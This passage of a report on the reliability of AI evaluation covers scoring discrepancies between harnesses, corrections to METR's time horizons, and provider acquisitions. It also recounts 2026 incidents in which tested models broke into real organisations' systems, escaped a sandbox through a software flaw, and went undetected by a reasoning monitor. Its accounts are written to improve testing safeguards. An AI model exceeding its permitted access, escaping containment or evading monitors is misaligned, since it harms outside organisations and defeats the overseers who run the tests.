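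The programs worded the prompt differently and used different methods to determine the model's answer. The Berkeley code checked which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. Stanford's version gave credit only if the correct letter was the model's most likely next word out of all possible words. EleutherAI's version compared the probabilities of the full text of the four answers.

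Each of these is a defensible way to run a multiple-choice test, so it's hard to call any of them a bug. The mistake was comparing scores produced in different ways. EleutherAI later brought its version into line with the original. The separate implementations were useful mostly because nobody had documented the settings clearly enough for readers to see that they differed.

Masters and colleagues looked for similar differences in 50 popular code repositories for testing and training models. They list 37 cases in which two codebases get different success rates, costs or timings from comparable evidence. For Mistral's models, changing only the prompt template moved MMLU scores by up to 24.6 percentage points. Two ways of counting text that a model has already processed gave token counts that differed by a factor of two.

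Some of the differences come from how the software handles errors. If the program can't read a judge model's verdict, OpenAI's Evals software sometimes assigns a fixed score, while Inspect by default reports an error for that sample. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on the other 20 scores 60% if the harness counts crashes as failures and 75% if it leaves them out.

None of the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues examined reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. They counted one repository twice because it handles two kinds of test differently. Of the resulting 51 entries, 31 dropped failures without showing a count, 11 included them in the score and 9 recorded them somewhere less visible. Printing the number of crashes beside the score would take almost no work and would expose the problem every time, whereas a second harness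 would expose it only if it happened to treat crashes differently.

### Scoring the same answers twice

An evaluator who has saved a model's answers can score them again with another program. Because the answers are the same, any change in the result must come from the scoring. When Masters and colleagues did this, scores changed by up to 20.9 points. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher depended on the grader. On MLE-Bench, which uses machine learning competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another.

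*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), an audit of claims that smaller versions of models work as well as the originals, reports a larger change. Singh took one uncompressed model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and changed only the filter that picks out the final answer. Accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566. A filter that expects a bare number, for instance, may reject "$18" when the answer key has "18".

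This was an exploratory result for one model on one test. A strict filter can make sense for someone who needs answers in an exact format, but if the test is supposed to measure arithmetic, rejecting a correct answer because of a currency symbol is an error. The two filters must have disagreed on at least a third of the answers, so reading a few dozen of those answers would probably have shown what was happening without a new harness.

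In safety testing, the choice of scoring method can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models and used a language model to judge their open-ended answers. A simpler keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The paper also found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The two versions needed different scoring methods, so the gap could come from the format, the scoring or both, and it doesn't show that either version contains a bug.

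Two scorers can also agree on the total while disagreeing about many answers. If a second scorer wrongly rejects 6% of answers and wrongly accepts another 6%, its total will match a perfect scorer's. Singh found the same kind of cancellation between models. In 1,707 comparisons of a model with its compressed version, the two had identical accuracy 145 times, but in 128 of those cases they got different questions right. Anyone comparing two stacks should therefore compare them item by item.

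Singh also gives a formula for how many items it takes to show that two sets of results are equivalent. If the results differ on a share d of items, and the tester wants to show that the two totals are within a margin m of each other, the number needed is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The two constants allow a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the results equivalent and give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero. If two stacks disagree on 5% of tasks, it takes about 770 tasks to show that their totals are within two points of each other, and about 3,100 to show that they're within one. With 100 tasks, which is a lot for a test of agents, the narrowest margin that can be shown is about 5.6 points. A funder who pays for a second stack to confirm the first can expect it to confirm agreement only within a fairly wide margin unless the task set is large.

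### Faults inside the harness

Users of public harnesses regularly report scoring errors. Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 reports and requests, of which 8.3%, or about 1,370, concerned scoring errors. Missing features (24.3%) and poor documentation (20.3%) were more common, but neither is really a malfunction. Without those two categories, scoring errors make up about 15% of the total.

These figures are a biased sample of errors because people report only what they notice, and users notice crashes more readily than slightly wrong scores. The true share of scoring errors could be much higher than 8.3%, but the reports don't show how much higher. The study also covers only popular harnesses, mostly ones with at least 500 endorsements on the code-hosting site GitHub. Only 8.8% of the harnesses warn users when scores get worse from one run to the next.

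Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a silent error in a harness they built to test AI agents on machine learning research. One part was written in Python and another in Go. A default value on one side hid the verdict computed on the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Tests of the individual parts, tests of the parts working together and an inspection of the output all missed the error. They found it only by searching through the database.

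This is a good case for a second implementation, because a harness with its own code for recording verdicts would probably have recorded a different verdict from the first as soon as a script failed. It also supports a check that takes less work: running a script that is certain to fail through the whole system and looking at what the database records.

In the same project, agents' scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published result, and Gilda and Gilda wrongly suspected the harness. The scores stopped there because the language model always picked the same component for its solution, and that component could do no better. A second harness would have produced the same limit, which would have helped to rule out a fault in the first.

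### METR's time horizons

METR publishes the analysis code and raw data behind its time horizons, so outsiders can check the calculation without running any models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in that calculation, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time t that a task takes a skilled human:

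chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fit the results, but its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². Adding such a penalty is a common technique called regularization, which stops a fit from settling on extreme values. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explains in a note for the organisation that the penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow.

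A shallow curve exaggerates a strong model's horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. If the curve's slope, β, is 1, it falls to 50% at 8 hours. If β is 0.9, it falls to 50% at about 9.3 hours. METR has few tasks long enough to correct this error, so the best models were affected most. For weak models, the penalty tended to make the 50% horizon too short. METR fixed the problem by making the penalty too small to matter.

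Barry doesn't say who noticed the mistake, so it can't be counted as one that outside checking caught. But a second analysis could easily catch this kind of error, because someone who wrote the fit from the formula would have left out the penalty and got different horizons. Two correct programs given the same data should agree almost exactly, so a 20% gap would have stood out. The gap is small next to METR's confidence intervals, but those mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the set.

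Barry then tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. Several changed the results by more than the mistake had:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
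| Allowing for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

Only the top row corrects an error. The others are choices on which competent analysts could differ, and most of them lower the estimates for recent models. Two teams that chose differently would get different horizons even if neither had a bug. Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. Adding tasks can reduce it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Funding new tasks would therefore improve the accuracy of these horizons more than funding another program to fit the curve.

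### What outsiders added

Most outside reanalyses of METR's data have questioned METR's choices more than its code. For example, *How to game the METR plot*, a post by an outside reader, points to an oddity in the estimate of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take between one and two hours, so its horizon ought to be longer than an hour. But it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. The estimate was calculated correctly from a curve that fitted the data badly.

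Another post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, redefines a model's horizon as the task length up to which it is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail sometimes. By this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Both figures come from METR's data but measure different things.

The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives each task its own difficulty instead of treating all tasks of the same length as equally hard. It finds that four growth curves fit past results about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. It also claims that METR's 80% horizons, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, are about ten times too long. For one recent model, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the reanalysis gave 5 minutes.

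METR already had doubts about its 80% horizons. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) had explained that it reads both horizons off a single curve. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve becomes shallower, which can lower the model's 80% horizon. But Barry, who had built a similar statistical model, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated researchers' guesses about task times as measurements, so that errors in the guesses looked like differences in difficulty.

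Three analyses of much the same data put the 80% horizon at very different lengths. Comparing them didn't settle which was right, but it showed that readers should put little weight on the 80% figure. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, then used METR's public records of individual runs in an analysis that allowed for errors in the task times. Using Barry's estimate of the size of those errors changed the result little. Korenblit also found signs that progress sped up in early 2024, but said the evidence only leaned that way.

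A second analysis can also be wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) reproduced METR's main result and then repeated the analysis using only tasks that had never been public. This moved the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks to mid-2039, almost a decade later than before. METR staff replied that the filter had also removed all the very short tasks, the only ones the oldest models could do. Restoring those tasks brought the date back to mid-2030, about half a year later than without the filter. abstractapplic corrected the post and said it would have been sensible to show METR the numbers first.

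In this case, the first team checked the second team's work in a few comments under a blog post. A funder who pays for independent analysis should allow such exchanges before publication, even though they make the two analyses slightly less independent.

### Checking the tasks

A second harness that runs a faulty task will usually repeat the fault, so people have to examine the tasks themselves. For example, abstractapplic, who had written one of METR's tasks, noticed that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one. Knowing which version was easier helped abstractapplic spot the problem in numbers that anyone could have seen.

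Organised reviews can find far more errors. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs. OpenAI then discarded 68.3% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a valid solution. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed, and OpenAI later reported faults in those too.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a study which found that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. The report also lists METR's correction of its time horizons among its outputs, alongside new research. This is good practice, because evaluators who treat corrections as embarrassing will look for fewer errors.

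After registering the study's plan, Gringras realised that the questions chosen to measure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, actually tested factual recall. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test and kept the old questions as a control.

Organisations can also try their tests on each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Neither reran the other's tests, so the exercise could reveal behaviour that a developer had overlooked but couldn't confirm the developer's existing scores. In OpenAI's test of factual errors, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company's models did better depends on how the scorer counts refusals, which is another choice of settings.

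### The cost of looking

Reanalyzing another team's data costs little because that team has already paid to collect it. Korenblit needed only a computer and METR's files. By May 2025, METR had spent more than $150,000 on timing people on its tasks, not counting the bounties for writing tasks or the systems for running these trials. A rival task set would need its own human times. Testing one new model takes METR about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks.

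Readers can check only what evaluators publish. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic but can't see whether a hidden task is broken. Singh audited 16 claims about compressed models and found that none came with item-by-item results for the tests it relied on. Masters and colleagues point out that lost records are expensive to replace, because software and models change and the cost of testing leading models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

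They propose that evaluators publish the scoring rule and the full record of each run, except for sensitive parts, and list anything they leave out. Researchers can use old records to answer questions that nobody asked at the time. In the published data from one safety test, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe involved forbidden tool calls. For a funder, paying an evaluator to clean and release its records is probably the cheapest way to get a second opinion. Where tasks must stay private, the funder could pay a reviewer to inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

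Logs can even reveal faults in a scaffold. Gringras tested one that splits a question into parts and hands them to several copies of a model, and it lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. The logs showed that this happened because the copies were usually answering multiple-choice questions without seeing the answer options. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 questions that went in, but any given copy received them in at most five.

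Errors are harder to catch by reading the code when the reader shares them with the builder. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Gringras took precautions, such as hiding the models' names from the judge and running every model through the same code, and the main finding held when Opus was excluded. Gringras still asks an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model, which would require someone to fund a second stack.

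## One testing company's fault at four AI developers in 2026

Irregular, an Israeli security company, runs hacking tests on unreleased AI models for several developers. In 2026, some of its test environments had internet access when they should have been closed, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems. The case fits the monoculture argument well, because one supplier's mistake affected four developers. But a second evaluator can't undo a break-in that a faulty sandbox allowed, though it can contradict a wrong score.

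### How the fault came to light

The tests at Anthropic were capture-the-flag exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The dates below come from Anthropic and two news reports, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

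| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reaches real systems during a test |
| From April | Three more incidents involve other Claude models |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own records and finds three incidents |
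| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular |
| Late July | Irregular tells the developers concerned |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| By 7 August | OpenAI and Meta acknowledge incidents in Irregular's tests |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

At least one environment was therefore open for about six months before anyone noticed. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. He also says Irregular solved the problem the same day, presumably the day the company learned of it.

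One advantage of sharing a supplier was that Anthropic's search apparently alerted the other three developers within days. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and the others heard before the end of the month. If the four had used unrelated suppliers, they would not have had this channel.

The public waited much longer to learn that the failures shared a cause. In early August, Irregular refused to tell Martin whether the fault had affected any other clients, and it later said it had held back its account until its customers had spoken publicly. For seven weeks, readers could easily have thought the announcements described unrelated failures.

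### Anthropic's three searches

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The search relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and it missed some transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for an independent review by METR, before METR had reported any findings.

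Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test a scan well. A scan that missed a fifth of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Claude was also judging transcripts of other Claude models. When Anthropic tested a different set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. The monitor had concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. METR's investigation is therefore worth having even after such a large search, provided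 METR doesn't rely on Claude alone to read the transcripts.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incident rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, with most incidents occurring after hundreds of steps. At 1 in 10,000, a back-check of 500 random runs has about a 5% chance of including an incident, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs. Even if the sample includes an incident, a reviewer might not recognise it, because attacking is the task in a hacking test and the logs are full of attacks. Irregular says existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate activity.

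### One scenario or several

Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario". Its account focuses on a test in which an invented company's name matched a real web domain that Irregular's background check had missed. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and it describes a matching name in only one of them. The two companies agree that unintended internet access was the main problem.

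If only one scenario was faulty, a better check of company names might have prevented most of the harm. If several scenarios had an open connection, the fault was probably in how Irregular set up its environments or agreed on their settings with customers, and it could have affected many more tests.

Anthropic's account seems more reliable on this point because it draws on the company's own transcripts and describes each incident separately, while Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details. But the two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Irregular also says the issues arose in one of its "evaluation sets", so it may be using "scenario" to mean a group of related tests.

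### What a second supplier would have changed

If Irregular had tested models for two of the four developers and a rival had tested the others, the fault would have reached two developers instead of four. That benefit depends on developers choosing different suppliers. A developer that wants to compare two suppliers' results has to hire both.

If all four developers had hired both testers, Irregular's fault would still have reached all four. Each developer would also have risked a similar accident at the rival, since adding any tester brings this risk.

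Comparing the suppliers' scores probably wouldn't have revealed the fault. If it changed the outcome of one run in 10,000, it would move a model's success rate by 0.01 percentage points. On a test that models pass about half the time, detecting a difference that small would take roughly 400 million runs at each supplier. If models had often used the connection in less dramatic ways, such as looking up hints, their scores might have risen enough for a comparison to reveal the fault. But Irregular says the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

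A rival supplier would also have had no reason to inspect Irregular's network settings, so those settings needed a separate check whether or not a rival existed.

### Checking the connection itself

The most direct check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test begins. An open connection should show up on the first attempt, so the check takes little work and doesn't depend on a model doing something rare.

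The person who checks a test environment needs a written record of what access the test should have. Irregular says some realistic tests need controlled internet access, so a checker who didn't know that a particular test should be closed could find an open connection and see nothing wrong. The checker should preferably be someone who didn't set up the environment, since anyone who misunderstood the settings would probably misread the result too.

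In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that can't complete a task may look for a way around it. Finally, it asks them to have the model itself try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test starts.

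Anthropic wants prompts to include an instruction not to access the internet. The earlier prompts included only a claim that there was no access. During the test, a monitor that knows the permitted limits should alert a human and end the run if the model exceeds them.

These measures are also redundancy, but they put several different barriers around one test. A funder could pay an engineer to make such checks at several testing companies for much less than a new testing company would cost.

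### Two incidents with other causes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July, after deliberately giving models internet access to make the test resemble a real attack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible in the remaining run. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

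AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. Checking the connection wouldn't have helped, since it was open on purpose.

AISI was already, in effect, a second evaluator for Anthropic and OpenAI, and it ran these tests in its own environment. Having a second evaluator didn't prevent the accidents at Irregular, and AISI had a different accident of its own. The two testers also shared some weaknesses. Both ran models without their usual filters, and neither set clear limits on which outside systems the models could act against or watched the runs closely enough to stop them in time. AISI calls its choices common practice in the field, and two suppliers that follow the same practice can fail for similar reasons even if they share no code.

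At least one other stack may have avoided these problems. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

AISI's separate test added useful evidence about the models. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents at Irregular were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. Constantin similarly treats them as a supplier problem, since a model that attacks targets in a hacking exercise is doing its assigned task.

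In September, Anthropic revised its view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model behaved much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an Italian news report, AISI similarly found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that it was dealing with a real person.

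Two evaluators had therefore seen the same model behave in much the same way in different environments. Their agreement is better evidence about the model than four developers' announcements about one supplier's tests. It also supports the earlier argument for having a second evaluator with its own methods, though AISI got this evidence partly by accident.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had a different cause. OpenAI was testing the models in its own sandbox, and they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Despite the flaw, a simple connection test could have shown the sandbox to be closed, as OpenAI intended. A second supplier wouldn't have fixed the flaw either.

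OpenAI later had AI agents attack its training environments to look for such weaknesses, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In October, OpenAI said it had resumed training its most capable models and intended to block their internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

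### New rules for outside testers

Governments have so far mostly offered advice. On 16 October, three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. It recommends allowing only approved network connections where possible, routing them through a monitored gateway, and working with independent auditors. It also advises operators to confirm that these limits and the shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

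AISI tightened its own controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It wants to help set industry standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

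Anthropic's rules have more force because it can withhold unreleased models from testers that don't accept them. The rules seem sensible, but they let a developer set conditions for the organisations that test it. A funder that wants evaluators to stay independent might prefer that a body outside the companies maintain such rules.

Contracts could also help. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that when a testing company discovers a faulty configuration, its customers should be able to find out whether the fault affected their runs. That would require the company to record the configuration of every run. These records would also show whether Irregular's fault was in one scenario or several.

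METR's investigation could answer some of these questions. Its agreement with Anthropic initially covers eight weeks and can be extended. METR gets access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

These terms are much better than those for another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For that review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions, but the funder of an outside investigation should ask who controls publication as well as what the investigators can see.

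Irregular has promised a white paper on running these tests securely, but it doesn't appear to be out yet. Until Irregular explains which settings were wrong and in how many tests, other testing companies will find it harder to check whether they have the same fault.

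## What happens when a provider is bought, closes or loses its funding

A provider can fail its users without making a technical mistake like Irregular's. A company with an interest in the results may buy it, its owner may close it, its main funder may leave, or whoever controls it may give it a different job. Users lose different things in each case, and some take much longer to replace than others.

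### Purchase by an interested company

Neptune made software for recording and comparing the training runs of AI models. OpenAI agreed to buy the company in December 2025. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), OpenAI had used the software for more than a year and planned to keep it for itself. In a notice to customers, Neptune (2025) gave users of its hosted service 92 days to leave. On 5 March 2026, it would switch off the service and permanently delete any remaining data.

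To make the move easier, Neptune offered an export tool, refunds for unused time and a promise not to pass customers' content to OpenAI. But it took 12 days to publish its first guide to moving to a specific rival product, and it added another only 16 days before the shutdown. Customers who ran Neptune on their own servers could negotiate separate terms, but they had to download the installation files before Neptune deleted them on 8 March.

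Three months is a short time to replace a research tool. Apollo Research spent about that long testing Inspect, and still had to move its old tests afterwards.

OpenAI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes an open-source tool for testing AI applications and attacking them to find weaknesses. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into its own business platform and continue the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting models from many providers and said that 130,000 developers used the tool each month.

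Promptfoo's users kept their software, but its new owner, OpenAI, has its own models to promote. The project can't regain its independence from model developers while OpenAI owns it, though users can switch to another tool at any time.

Three months later, OpenAI announced that it would close its own hosted testing service, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says existing tests will become read-only on 31 October 2026 and the service will shut down on 30 November. That is twice the notice Neptune gave. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) explains how to recreate tests by hand, warns that some scores may not match the old ones, and advises users to check any recreated grader before relying on it. Anyone who ran both tools to compare their results will have to find a replacement for Evals.

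Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could affect many more people. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Its platform hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, so a change in its terms could affect evaluators who have never paid it anything. Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

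Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Hugging Face's co-founder Clem Delangue also says it will remain neutral, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to notice an obvious breach, but Huang doesn't say how long they will last or who could enforce them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that Nvidia could make the hosted models run fastest on its own chips, which would give it an advantage without clearly breaking any promise.

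A purchase can also end a tool's access to models. After SpaceX bought the parent company of the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November 2026. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI couldn't be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract. If an AI developer bought an independent evaluator, rival developers might refuse to let it test their unreleased models.

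### Risk of capture and evidence of altered results

These purchases give the buyers a motive and an opportunity to influence results, but that isn't evidence that they have done so. According to two unnamed people quoted by NDTV, the US Justice Department has asked whether the Hugging Face deal, which hasn't closed, would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The inquiry is about competition and doesn't show wrongdoing.

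Outsiders can look directly for evidence of capture in an open-source tool. They could save the last version of Promptfoo from before the purchase, score the same set of answers with that version and the current one, and read the cases where the scores differ. If the changes repeatedly favoured OpenAI's models and had no good technical explanation, that would be evidence of capture. This comparison would miss subtler forms of influence, such as a decision not to write a test that might make OpenAI look bad. Outsiders could check for some of these by recording how long the tool takes to support new models from OpenAI and from its rivals.

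Results can also change when nobody has a bad motive. Perspective API was a Google service that scored text for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. The survey found that results shifted when Google retrained the model without notice, and that researchers could measure disparities in the scores but couldn't explain them. A saved copy of the old model would have helped, but users of a hosted service don't normally get one.

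Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a research field should build and govern its own measurement tools. They think the main obstacle is how little the field values infrastructure work, rather than technical difficulty. Their proposal would reduce the risks from unannounced changes and from owners with conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't remove the risk of running out of money, because shared tools still need funding.

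### Closure

Papers with Code was a website that linked machine learning papers to their code and published results. Meta, its owner, closed it in July 2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that the closure caused a loss of information that isn't fully recoverable, including old benchmark tables and links between papers and independent implementations of their methods.

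The damage may be smaller than that suggests. Coursera points out that a final copy of the site's data, including evaluation tables, is still available on GitHub, and that volunteers keep a second copy on Hugging Face. But neither copy has results added since the closure, and some users' files may have disappeared. Arnaud, who had received no warning of the closure, describes in *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration* looking for datasets uploaded to the old site and finding none.

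PapersWithCode took about ten months to replace. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a new version of the site, which launched in May 2026 and had about 3,000 evaluation results after its first week. Niels works for Hugging Face, which also hosts the second copy of the old data. The new site and that copy could therefore both suffer if Nvidia changed Hugging Face's priorities.

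When a developer retires a model, evaluators can lose the ability to check old results. For example, OpenAI plans to withdraw o3 from its standard service on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders will need special access to repeat METR's comparison of o3 under two harnesses, however much money they have. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, but it may give as little as two weeks for preview models. An evaluator who suspects a fault in an old result should rerun the test before the model is withdrawn.

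### Loss of a main funder

When a provider loses its main funder, its code and hosted services may keep working for a while. Users usually lose staff time first, as happened with the Inspect Evals library. If that library had lost all its funding, its staff would soon have needed other jobs, and users would have lost the people who understood why the code worked as it did.

How long a provider can survive depends on its savings and on how much of its budget came from the lost funder. If it spends the same amount as before:

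months of survival = savings / (monthly spending × lost share of income)

Suppose a provider spends $100,000 a month and has $600,000 saved. If it loses a funder that covered 70% of its budget, its savings will last about 8.6 months. If the funder covered a third, they will last 18 months. Limiting any one funder's share, as discussed earlier, therefore gives a provider more time to replace the lost funding.

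A small rescue grant that arrives while a provider's staff are still there may do more good than a large one a year later, when a new team would have to learn the system from its code and documentation. This favours a funder who can make a bridging grant within weeks, even if a larger funder will eventually take over.

### Change of mandate

An organisation can also keep its staff and budget but be given a different job. In 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People who relied on the institute could reasonably wonder whether its priorities had changed when "safety" was dropped from its name, but the new name alone doesn't show that CAISI stopped any particular test or altered a result. Checking that would require comparing its tests, the staff assigned to them and its published findings before and after the change.

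A change of mandate mostly affects future work. Users may lose tests for dangers that no longer interest the people in charge, but earlier results remain as reliable as before. An outside group could reproduce a published test within weeks or months, but would probably need much longer to get the access to unreleased models or secret information that a government body can have.

The best protection is a second provider under separate control. Two laboratories under the same ministry could both receive new instructions on the same day. A nonprofit or another country's institute is less exposed to the ministry's decisions, though it may lack the first provider's legal powers or secure facilities.

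### What an open licence protects

Promptfoo says its code is still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. If OpenAI neglected the project, users could make a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of the code. OpenAI could license future versions differently, but people could keep using the versions it had already released.

A fork doesn't include the original's hosted service, its users' stored records, or private tasks such as METR's. An evaluator could leave an encrypted copy of its private tasks with a trusted organisation, which would pass it to a successor if the evaluator closed. Each extra copy makes a leak slightly more likely, so this makes most sense for tasks that would be very expensive to replace.

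A licence to use a provider's code does not give a successor project access to unreleased models. Developers grant that access to particular organisations, and they could refuse a successor even if it used the same code.

Maintainers may be the hardest thing to replace. Promptfoo had 23 staff when OpenAI agreed to buy it. A fork wouldn't need to replace those who worked on sales and operations, but it would still need engineers to keep up with changes to many companies' models. Inspect Evals shows how difficult that can be even for people who already know the code.

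A funder who only wants the work to continue can use a new fork if someone is ready to maintain it. The fork won't help catch errors, though, because it starts with all the original's bugs.

### Continuous use, standby or a plan for moving

A funder can prepare for the loss of a provider in several ways. The delays in this table are rough estimates:

| Arrangement | What it requires | Benefit while the first provider still works | Delay if the first provider fails |
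|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider in continuous use | Full staff and regular tests of current models | Its results can reveal errors | Days or weeks, if it has spare capacity |
| Provider on standby | Working software, access agreements and trial runs | Very little | Weeks, if the last trial run succeeded |
| Tested plan for moving | Regular exports and an occasional trial move | Trial moves can reveal missing records | Months, if a suitable alternative exists |

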